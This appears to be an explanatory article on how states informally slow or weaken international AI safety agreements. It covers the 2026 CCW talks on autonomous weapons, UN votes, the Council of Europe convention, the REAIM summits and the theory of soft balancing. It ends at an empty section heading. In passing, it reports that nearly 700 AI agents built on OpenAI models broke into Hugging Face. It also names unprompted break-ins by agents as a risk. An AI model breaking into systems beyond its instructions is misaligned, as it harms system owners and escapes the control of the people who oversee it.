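# Informal resistance by states to international AI safety agreements

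## How international AI safety agreements are made, and where they can be held up

An international AI safety agreement is any joint undertaking by states to reduce serious risks from artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include weapons that choose their own targets and AI agents that break into computer systems without being instructed to. A few of these agreements are legally binding treaties, but most are political declarations. In some, states promise little more than to meet again.

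A government that dislikes an international AI safety agreement can say so, vote against it and refuse to join. It can also resist informally, trying to slow, weaken or stall the agreement without openly opposing it. For example, it might ask for more time, propose weaker verbs, suggest that another body would handle the subject better, or sign and then do very little. Researchers know informal resistance mainly from trade, climate and arms-control talks and have hardly studied it in AI diplomacy. There is better evidence on how AI agreements are made, because several sets of talks reached a decision, or failed to, in 2026.

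### The forms an agreement can take

The loosest form of agreement is the summit declaration, which leaders or ministers endorse at the end of a meeting without taking on any legal duty. G7 leaders adopted nine such declarations at Évian, France, in June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material among the commitments. The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 has also produced declarations of this kind.

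A UN process takes longer and is open to all 193 member states. The General Assembly creates a body by resolution and sets its task and term. The current example is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and heard a report from a 40-member scientific panel.

A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, and only once enough of them have done so. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. The United States and ten other non-members took part in the drafting, which lasted two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

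Government testing institutes cooperate through a network launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, but membership does not commit anyone to withholding a model.

Two governments can also negotiate directly with each other. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for the United States and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

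International limits on AI development exist only as proposals. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an agreement on technologies with global security implications. The model was nuclear non-proliferation, under which most states forgo a technology and accept inspections. The call was one item in a resolution mostly about AI in European democracy, which passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Some campaigners want to go further and halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities.

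### Agenda, mandate and text

An agreement passes through roughly the same stages whatever its form. Somebody first has to get the subject onto an agenda. States then agree on a mandate, draft a text, adopt it, ratify it if it is a treaty, carry it out, and meet again to review its implementation.

The fullest recent example is a conference held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, for more than ten years. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules fairly openly, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which is based on Reuters reporting. Because of that openness, the conference is better evidence of what the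 CCW's procedure permits than of hidden motives.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday of the five-day conference, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, a serious loss of negotiating time in so short a conference. A state can object to the agenda without taking a position on weapons, which makes this stage attractive to a state that would rather not argue about the substance.

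A mandate fixes what a body may produce and by when, and disputes over it are often about the choice of verb. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on one. By Løvold's account, a clear majority at first backed a 2028 deadline, and a dozen states would have accepted a single year. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. States that agree to negotiate a protocol accept that a treaty is the expected result, while agreeing to elaborate an instrument is a weaker commitment. The words "by consensus" also preserve every party's veto for those two years.

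Diplomats reach such wording on a shared screen. They put disputed words in square brackets, with the alternatives alongside, and the brackets have to come off before adoption. A state that wants a weaker text can bracket a great deal and then give the brackets up one at a time, each in return for a softer phrase. Løvold's account allows a reconstruction of how the mandate changed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
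|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All operative parts in brackets: "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
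| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and part of this happened behind closed doors. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, judged the result more favourably. She called it a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument remained open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nobody disputes that the mandate leaves the legal status unsettled.

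According to Løvold, delegates murmured in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Outsiders can't check this. To other negotiators, a delegation still waiting for instructions looks much the same as one whose government prefers not to send any.

### Adoption: consensus and majority voting

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant objects. This is easier to achieve than unanimous approval, since a state can stay silent without agreeing, but in the CCW it still gives each of the 128 parties a veto. A reluctant state may never need to use its veto, because drafters who expect an objection weaken the text beforehand, as the pro-treaty majority did that Friday night. When one government objects openly, others with milder doubts can stay silent, so the record may omit some states that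 were glad to see the text blocked.

A reasonable defence of the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. An agreement on autonomous weapons without them would mostly restrain states with little to give up. Løvold concludes instead that states serious about rules on these weapons will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

Under majority voting, no single state can block a decision. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which, by the International Committee of the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A month later, the same demand failed in the CCW, which decides by consensus. The states involved were largely the same, so the decision rule explains most of the difference.

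A text can also pass by vote despite the objections of powerful states. In late November another Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, although the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The article, citing the UN, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the draft had 58% of the vote, which was enough to pass. The full Assembly requires a two-thirds majority only on questions it treats as important. A vote cannot bind the states that voted against the text, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

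Russia had drafted that text with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Its deputy UN envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the opposing countries of using tricks to delay important decisions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Three days earlier, his government had held out against the word "negotiate" in Geneva. Accusations of stalling are part of the diplomacy, and voting against a text is open opposition, whatever the motive.

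### Ratification, implementation and review

After a treaty is adopted, its full duties begin only with ratification and entry into force. Signing it signals support, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, from the European Union, as of 23 October 2026. The European Union is not a member, so all three required member ratifications were still missing, although fifteen members had signed.

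A signatory can therefore keep such a treaty out of force by not ratifying it. But a delay is weak evidence of reluctance, because ratification may require a vote in parliament, consultations between ministries or new domestic law. Even the European Union took twenty months from signature to ratification. North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and announced that it would next carry out a legal analysis and align its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. States may also be cautious for a more political reason, according to Portfolio, because entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and gradually build shared expectations.

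Agreements that need no ratification can still stall during implementation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can do much, each government needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He added that the channel would probably need its own technical staff. A government could plausibly cite any of these steps as a reason for delay.

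Review is the easiest stage to lose because few people outside the process notice when it doesn't happen. At the November conference, procedural disputes prevented the parties from reviewing states' implementation of the CCW at all, which Nakamitsu said was disappointing. A body's mandate can also run out. The UN's Global Dialogue is authorized for only one more session, in May 2027, so states that find it tiresome can let it lapse instead of abolishing it. G7 ministers updated a reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but the leaders' texts a month later did not mention it. Tanner and colleagues, who note the omission, give no reason for it, and it may not be significant.

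### Who holds power over frontier AI

Rules for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, have to apply in the few places where companies build and run those models. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

Control over chips is just as uneven, though more countries share it. The United States uses export licences to decide which American chips China may buy. On 16 November 2026 it moved to tighten those limits and extend them to computing power that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China can respond by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to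 the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Neither the United States nor China can quickly replace Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, or the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Taiwan and the Netherlands have both aligned themselves with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains.

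In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an opinion essay written before the US–China talks of 2026, Leicht argues that limits on frontier development need American consent. Most frontier models come from the United States, which can regulate its companies at home and so wants little from other countries in return. An agreement led by China without American backing would probably fail as well, since governments that joined it would fear losing access to US chips and models. In Leicht's view, middle powers, states with enough technology, money or diplomatic weight to affect an agreement but not to impose one, have little to bargain with. The great powers may even see their proposals as attempts to catch up. Verification would also be difficult, because inspectors would need access to training processes and to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the American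 and Chinese governments increasingly guard as strategic secrets.

Leicht expects agreements to be late and narrow, and to follow a shock that aligns interests. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) likewise argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The incident channel fits that expectation, because Trump and Xi agreed to it after a summer in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The timing alone does not show that the break-in led to the agreement.

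The essay seems to overstate its case on other points. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, so not every country fears American displeasure, even if the organization achieves little. The argument also applies more to frontier development than to AI in general, since the Council of Europe's convention can enter into force without the United States or China.

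The United States and China remain far apart on international governance of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

### The position in December 2026

No international treaty on AI safety is known to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention would bind its parties, but as of October it had only one of the five ratifications it needs. The summit declarations, the UN dialogue and the network of testing institutes impose no legal duties. An incident channel between the United States and China has been promised, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not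 say on 10 November whether it was operating. By Bessent's account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month, the two sides also share an understanding that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. CCW parties have until 2028 to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the instrument's legal status is undecided. In December, the General Assembly was due to take up the Russian-drafted resolution in plenary, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida.

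## What counts as informal resistance

There is no settled definition of informal resistance. A workable one has four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The actor takes part in the talks or professes to support them, and does not openly reject the agreement.
2. Its conduct makes the agreement slower, weaker or less likely.
3. It intends that effect.
4. The conduct has an innocent explanation available, one that other participants could reasonably believe.

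Suppose a government says it favours an agreement to test AI models before release, but keeps asking for another round of expert consultations because it wants to delay the signing. Each round delays it by some months, and nobody at the talks can call the requests unreasonable because testing advanced models is technically difficult. This is informal resistance, but it would not be if any of these facts were different.

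### What each condition rules out

The first condition rules out open opposition. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported the initiative before. It said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of centralized global control, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. A state that takes part in talks can still fail the condition, as the United States did when it openly opposed binding rules in the CCW talks.

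The second condition excludes failed attempts. A state that asks for a postponement and doesn't get one has tried to resist, which may reveal a good deal about its motives, but the attempt hasn't weakened the agreement.

The third condition, intention, causes most of the difficulty. A government can hold up an agreement without wanting to. Its delegation may propose a long amendment on the last afternoon without realising that the interpreters leave at six, which is accidental obstruction. A foreign ministry with one official for AI, cyber security and outer space will miss deadlines and sign late, which is incapacity.

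Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from resistance, because the state does want the text changed, and the change may well weaken it. A government might ask to delete an inspection clause because it believes inspectors would leak model weights. If it is sincere, it should accept inspection rules that prevent leaks, whereas a resister would find another objection. Hard bargaining can also look like resistance, because a state may deliberately delay a text to win better access to chips. But that state wants a deal and will sign once it gets the access.

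In both cases the question is what the state would do if the others met its demand. Observers seldom see that happen, so they usually have to infer intention from records and patterns of conduct. A government can also have a sincere objection and still want the delay. It seems fair to call it a resister only if it would have acted differently had it not wanted the delay.

The fourth condition excludes obvious obstruction. If a delegation objected to every item on the agenda, the others would treat it as an opponent whatever it called itself, and it would face the diplomatic consequences of opposition. An innocent explanation lets a state avoid those consequences. The explanation can be true. For example, a government that welcomes a delay may truthfully report that its parliament is in recess.

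### Iklé's side effects and Kelley's strategic non-cooperation

Informal resistance partly overlaps with an older idea from the study of diplomacy. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". The word "ostensibly" allows for parties that have other aims. Iklé called this negotiating for side effects, meaning results of the talks that do not depend on an agreement. A government may negotiate to keep a channel open, to learn what the other side wants, to deceive it, to make propaganda, to impress third parties or in the hope that the other side will refrain from violence while the talks last.

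A government that negotiates for side effects may not care whether the talks produce an agreement. If it sends officials to an AI summit mainly to learn how far its rivals have progressed, and does nothing to obstruct the declaration, it is not resisting. It is resisting if the side effect it wants depends on there being no agreement, for instance if the talks give it time to develop a weapons programme that the agreement would limit.

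Judith Kelley's idea of strategic non-cooperation is that a state can withhold cooperation on one issue because of a wider concern. Her 2005 article, subtitled "why Iraq was not just about Iraq", examined the resistance of some European states to the United States in 2002 and 2003, around the time of the Iraq War. Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, class strategic non-cooperation as a diplomatic practice and a type of soft balancing, which restrains a threatening power by non-military means. In AI, a government might think an American-led testing scheme sensible but stay out of it because it resents American control of the chip trade.

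The overlap with informal resistance is only partial. Kelley's central case does not meet the first condition, because France and Germany publicly refused at the UN to authorize the invasion. Informal resistance can also have motives unrelated to American power, such as protecting a domestic industry.

### The refusals at Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the Bletchley Park series, ended with a non-binding leaders' declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, although sixty national governments did, including China's, according to Law Gazette.

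The American refusal was effectively open opposition. Washington gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that his government wanted to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". Alliance News also cited reports that, before the summit closed, the United States had raised concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". If so, that was a normal part of negotiating a text. A year later the United States endorsed the non-binding declaration of the next summit, held in India. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance. This record is consistent with an objection to the content of the Paris text.

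The British case is less obvious. The government said that it "agreed with much" of the declaration, and it signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. It objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a fellow peer five months later. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that a Downing Street spokesman insisted, "This isn't about the US", evidently because reporters suspected that Britain was following the United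 States.

If the suspicion was right, Britain gave a false reason for its refusal, but it refused in public, so its conduct still falls outside the definition of informal resistance. Wanting to stay close to an ally is also different from wanting the declaration to fail. The declaration came out on time with the support of sixty governments, and there is no evidence that British negotiators slowed or weakened it beforehand.

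### The military AI summit at A Coruña, February 2026

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are a better test, because many governments there did not sign and gave no reason. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending (41%) endorsed the closing document, *Pathways to Action*, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At Seoul in 2024, the figure was 60 of 96 (about 62%), according to The Japan Times (2024). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gives the positions of the United States and China at each summit.

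| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 60 of 96 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 at the close; 45 in total by July | No | No |

The document's requests are mild and unenforceable. In it, REAIM (2026) invites states to comply with applicable international law, to "consider" risk assessments, to encourage the appointment of a responsible official and to share information "where consistent with national security". The document's value therefore lies mostly in its endorsements, which RSIS treats as an indicator of support for limits on military AI. A state can weaken such a document a little by withholding its endorsement, even after the drafting is over.

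Some states that did not endorse the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in February were only slow to sign. The ministry's list of endorsers had grown to 45 states by July. A government that signs late may have been waiting for approval from its capital, so its absence in February is weak evidence of resistance.

The United States did not sign, which probably surprised few delegates because it had made its objections public well before the summit. It had voted against the UN resolution, and in January it had published a military AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", as Just Security noted.

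China comes closer to the definition. Li Chijiang, who led its delegation, told the summit that countries should comply with international humanitarian law and keep weapon systems under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Most of what he said is similar to the language of *Pathways to Action*, which China then declined to endorse. Just Security reports that China's main objection at Seoul had been to language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but *Pathways to Action* does not mention nuclear weapons.

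The 2026 text was more concrete than the earlier one, so China may have had sincere new reasons to dislike it, even though it looks as if China found a new objection once its demand was met. Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, suggested three reasons: the principles were vague, the framework could entrench Western technological dominance, and China needed room to develop its own military AI while it caught up. His explanation was not official. Wanting room to develop military AI would count as a motive for resistance if Chinese officials held it, whereas the objection to vague principles is a complaint about drafting.

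India did not sign either, according to Vision IAS's *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails* (2026). It had also not endorsed the Seoul text when CENJOWS, an Indian military think tank, described its approach as "wait and watch". India may have had a legal objection. Three months before A Coruña, it voted for the UN resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. The Permanent Mission of India's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) states that India does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflicts. *Pathways to Action* names human rights law among the rules that states should uphold. No Indian official is on record as giving this as the reason in Spain, so the connection is an inference, but India's position was public before the summit.

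That leaves several dozen governments with no known position. Attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington, and to a lesser extent Beijing, find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which every government might be safer if all accepted limits but each fears being the only one to keep them. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

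According to these accounts, most of the quiet non-signers were protecting themselves. A government that refuses to sign for fear of annoying Washington does not necessarily want others to refuse too. The discomfort that Afina described is closer to resistance, because a state that prefers vague principles has a reason to hope that concrete ones fail. But the evidence is thin. Reuters named only two people, a minister whose country signed and an adviser to the organisers, and a government that wanted the document to fail is unlikely to have told a news agency.

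The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) argues that the American and Chinese refusals contributed to other states' hesitancy. This is plausible, but it does not show whether the two states intended that effect. The drafting might be better evidence of intention than the decisions on signing. RSIS observes that the document omits three of the five core recommendations made by REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. It attributes that omission to the interests of nuclear-armed states but does not identify who asked for it.

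### Informal diplomacy

Informal resistance differs from informal diplomacy. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 report from the Geneva Graduate Institute by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, defines informal diplomacy as flexible, loosely structured channels of cooperation that include people outside government and aim to build trust and dialogue. "Informal" describes the channel in that definition, but in "informal resistance" it means that the opposition is undeclared. A state can resist informally through a very formal channel, for example by objecting to a conference agenda.

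The Geneva report presents informal diplomacy as a bridge to stronger rules and says it cannot replace binding regulation. It draws on surveys and interviews with experts, with Latin America as the main case, and concludes that cooperation is currently most feasible on training and capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks. Governments can work on these without revealing sensitive technical details. The evidence is expert opinion about what is feasible, so it cannot show that informal talks lead to agreements.

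The REAIM summits on military AI offer modest evidence that informal processes can feed into formal ones. Companies, academics and campaigners take part alongside states. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, then sponsored UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 resolution scheduled three days of exchanges in Geneva.

A reluctant state can still use an informal track. The Geneva report recommends starting with non-binding steps and dialogue in Latin America because binding regional agreements are unlikely there soon. A government that wanted no binding agreement could make the same recommendation indefinitely.

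### Companies and officials

An actor need not be a state to meet the four conditions. A company cannot sign a treaty, but it can sit on advisory bodies, publicly endorse an agreement and lobby to slow it down. For example, an AI developer might support mandatory testing but urge governments to wait for a technical standard it knows is years away. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so officials may struggle to check whether such advice is sincere. Experts in the Geneva survey trusted companies least of all the actors in AI governance, largely because of profit incentives and lack of transparency. This distrust is not evidence that any particular company has resisted an agreement.

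Officials can resist their own government's policy. Mayer (2009), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, argues that the toughest bargaining is often within nations, because an agreement that serves the national interest can still leave some factions worse off. A defence ministry that expects to lose from an AI agreement might ask for another legal review, or send its delegation instructions too late. If the head of government sincerely wants the agreement, the ministry meets all four conditions but the government as a whole does not. Foreign negotiators would probably see only that the state was slow. No case of this kind, involving either a company or a ministry, is well documented in AI negotiations.

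## Soft balancing: restraining a dominant power without force

A government may slow or weaken an agreement because it fears the country behind it. The theory of soft balancing describes how weaker states try to restrain a power they find threatening by non-military means, such as international institutions, coordinated diplomacy, economic measures and the denial of legitimacy. Scholars developed the theory to explain opposition to American wars, and its best-known cases concern armed force. There is no comparable set of cases on AI agreements, so applying the theory to them is an extrapolation.

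### Why no alliance formed against the United States

The concept of soft balancing amends balance of power theory. In that theory, no higher authority protects states, so when one grows dangerously strong, the others arm themselves or form alliances to contain it. This is called hard balancing, and European states practised it against Napoleon's France and later against Germany.

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many scholars expected other states to balance militarily against the United States. When they did not, some scholars began to wonder whether balance of power theory was obsolete or even wrong (Jervis 2019). T. V. Paul's 2005 article *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* put the American share of world military spending at more than 47%. Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither raised their defence budgets significantly nor formed a military coalition.

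Paul explained this by arguing that none of them feared conquest. Several had nuclear weapons. The United States had avoided direct intervention in separatist conflicts in China, India and Russia, and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown how hard it is to hold a hostile country. They worried instead about the American readiness to invade other states without UN approval. They responded with limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the UN, and left open the possibility of a stronger response.

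Robert Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, described measures that avoid challenging American military superiority directly but "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft balancing in the Americas*, quote his list of four mechanisms:

- **Denial of territory.** A state refuses to let the stronger power use its land, ports or airspace. Turkey's refusal to let American troops attack Iraq from its soil in 2003 is the usual example.
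- **Entangling diplomacy.** States use the rules and procedures of international institutions to slow the stronger power down.
- **Economic strengthening.** States build up their economies together, for instance in a trade bloc that excludes the stronger power, so that the gap in power narrows over time.
- **Signals of resolve.** States show one another that they would join a coalition against the stronger power, which makes a tougher coalition easier to form later.

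Entangling diplomacy comes closest to informal resistance, because a request for another review or a further UN decision can serve both purposes. Pape thought the stakes were high because of the signals of resolve. He warned that soft balancing could become the basis for hard balancing if the United States continued its aggressive unilateral policies, and he urged it to give up the systematic use of preventive war.

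### Paul's definitions and conditions

The definition of soft balancing has changed. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) quotes an early version in which Paul counted limited arms buildups and ad hoc joint exercises as soft balancing. His 2018 book, *Restraining Great Powers*, leaves these out. As quoted by Paul and colleagues, the book defines soft balancing as restraining a state's power or aggressive policies through institutions, informal diplomatic coalitions and economic sanctions, in order to make its aggressive actions less legitimate and its goals harder to reach. This definition covers fewer means but more targets, since the target no longer has to be the world's strongest state.

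In the 2005 article, Paul gave three conditions under which states choose soft balancing over an arms race:

- The dominant power's strength and military conduct worry them, but do not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty.
- It supplies economic and security benefits that they cannot simply replace.
- It cannot easily retaliate, because their efforts either are not overt or do not challenge it by military means.

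The 2018 book gives four broader reasons why soft balancing has become attractive, especially since the Cold War. Economies depend on one another, military technology (nuclear weapons above all) favours the defender, most states accept that borders should not change by force, and no great power has an expansionist ideology. The book also lists seven conditions that help soft balancing succeed: a low threat, a high value placed on international legitimacy, the recent end of a major conflict, flourishing institutions, a military advantage for defenders, close economic ties and support at home. Paul describes these conditions as ideals and does not require all seven. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the book's case studies do not examine them all thoroughly.

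Close economic ties and a defensive advantage appear on both lists, so states are most likely to try soft balancing when it is most likely to work. This makes it hard to tell whether a success came from the method or from favorable conditions. The book's historical cases follow the same pattern. Soft balancing had some success in the decades after 1815, when the European powers managed their disputes through the Concert of Europe, and again between 1991 and 2010. It failed in the 1930s, when the League of Nations tried to restrain Japan, Germany and Italy.

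### Opposition to the Iraq war, 2002–2003

The founding case began in September 2002, when President George W. Bush asked the UN to act against Iraq for failing to disarm. France and Russia objected to an American draft that they thought would implicitly permit an attack. In November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which set up new inspections and warned Iraq of "serious consequences" but did not explicitly threaten force. The United States agreed to return to the Council for discussions before taking military action.

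France, Germany and Russia, joined by China, then asked that the inspectors get more time. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain introduced a second resolution, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The French and German leaders proposed at least four more months of inspections. In NATO, opponents of the war twice blocked a proposal to support Turkey in the event of war, arguing that the Security Council had not yet reviewed the inspectors' report, but they later relented. On 5 March France, Germany and Russia announced that they would not let a resolution authorizing force pass, and the United States invaded two weeks later without one.

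Most of this was open opposition, not informal resistance. Whether an act counts as soft balancing depends on its target and purpose, so a state can practise it openly or quietly.

Paul argues that opponents of the Iraq invasion partly succeeded. They did not stop it, but in his view they made it less legitimate, and other countries then demanded UN approval before they would send peacekeepers. He also counts it as a partial victory that the United States accepted a June 2004 UN resolution returning partial sovereignty to an Iraqi government. But by then the United States was fighting an insurgency and had its own reasons to hand over power, so the effect of the diplomacy is difficult to separate from the effect of a war that was going badly.

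His other case, the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, ended similarly. Russia and China kept the UN from approving the campaign, but the Security Council rejected their call for a halt by twelve votes to three. Russia later gained a part in the settlement, but largely by helping to persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms.

### Latin America, 1898–1936

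Friedman and Long make the strongest claim that soft balancing can succeed. From the Spanish-American War of 1898 onward, the United States repeatedly sent troops into Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. Argentina and Mexico led an effort to establish a norm against such interventions through international law, regional organizations, bilateral diplomacy and public argument.

Friedman and Long treat the Western Hemisphere as a system with only one great power, although the world had several at the time. In 1900 American income per person was nearly seven times the Latin American average. In 1906 the United States had 26 large modern battleships, while Argentina had five small ones and Mexico none. Hard balancing would have required an ally from outside the region, but Spain had just lost its war with the United States, which had also steadily pushed Britain out of Central America and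 the Caribbean.

Friedman and Long argue that the campaign contributed to a "tidal shift" in American policy that lasted from the 1930s into the 1950s and arguably beyond. At an inter-American conference in Buenos Aires in 1936, the United States accepted a protocol against intervention without the reservation it had attached to a similar text three years earlier. Friedman and Long also dispute Pape's warning, because this case of soft balancing did not lead to an arms race. The United States intervened less overtly, and in their view it gained a great deal at lower cost.

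This evidence has an important advantage over the evidence on Iraq, because historians can read the governments' private correspondence, whereas work on recent cases relies mostly on what leaders said in public. The outcome is also known. But American leaders had other reasons to change course, since the occupations were expensive and the Depression had reduced the money available, so it is safer to say that soft balancing contributed to the change than that it caused it. The restraint also had limits, as the CIA helped to overthrow the government of Guatemala in 1954. This suggests that the norm worked better against marine landings than against covert action.

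### The argument premise by premise

The case for soft balancing rests on six premises:

1. One state is far more powerful than the others.
2. The others see its power, or the way it uses that power, as a threat to their security.
3. They find hard balancing impossible, or too costly for a threat of this size.
4. They coordinate non-military measures to restrain it.
5. They reasonably expect these measures to make it less able to threaten them.
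6. They would not have acted in this way if it had been less powerful.

Scholars disagree about why critics of the United States coordinated their diplomacy in 2003, though few deny that they did so or that the United States was far stronger than they were. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the sixth premise is essential because soft balancing gets its importance from balance of power theory. If a state would have opposed a policy whoever proposed it, its opposition is not evidence of how states respond to concentrated power. They call such opposition policy bargaining, an ordinary dispute over what should be done.

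Taken literally, the sixth premise is too easy to satisfy, because a much weaker United States could not have invaded Iraq and nobody would have needed to oppose it. A more useful comparison keeps the policy the same and changes the power behind it. France was objecting to American power if it opposed the invasion because a victory would leave the United States free to dominate others, including France, but not if it would have opposed any country's invasion of Iraq.

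Scholars also disagree about what counts as a threat. According to Friedman and Long, Pape includes indirect threats, such as instability that spreads from a war or a precedent for further attacks. Brooks and Wohlforth accept only a threat that comes directly from the dominant power. France feared that an occupation of Iraq would produce more terrorism in Europe. Under Pape's definition, that fear can motivate soft balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth see it as a fear of terrorists, and think France was bargaining over how to deal with them. Some of the argument over Iraq is therefore about definitions and would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts.

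### Four rival explanations and four cases

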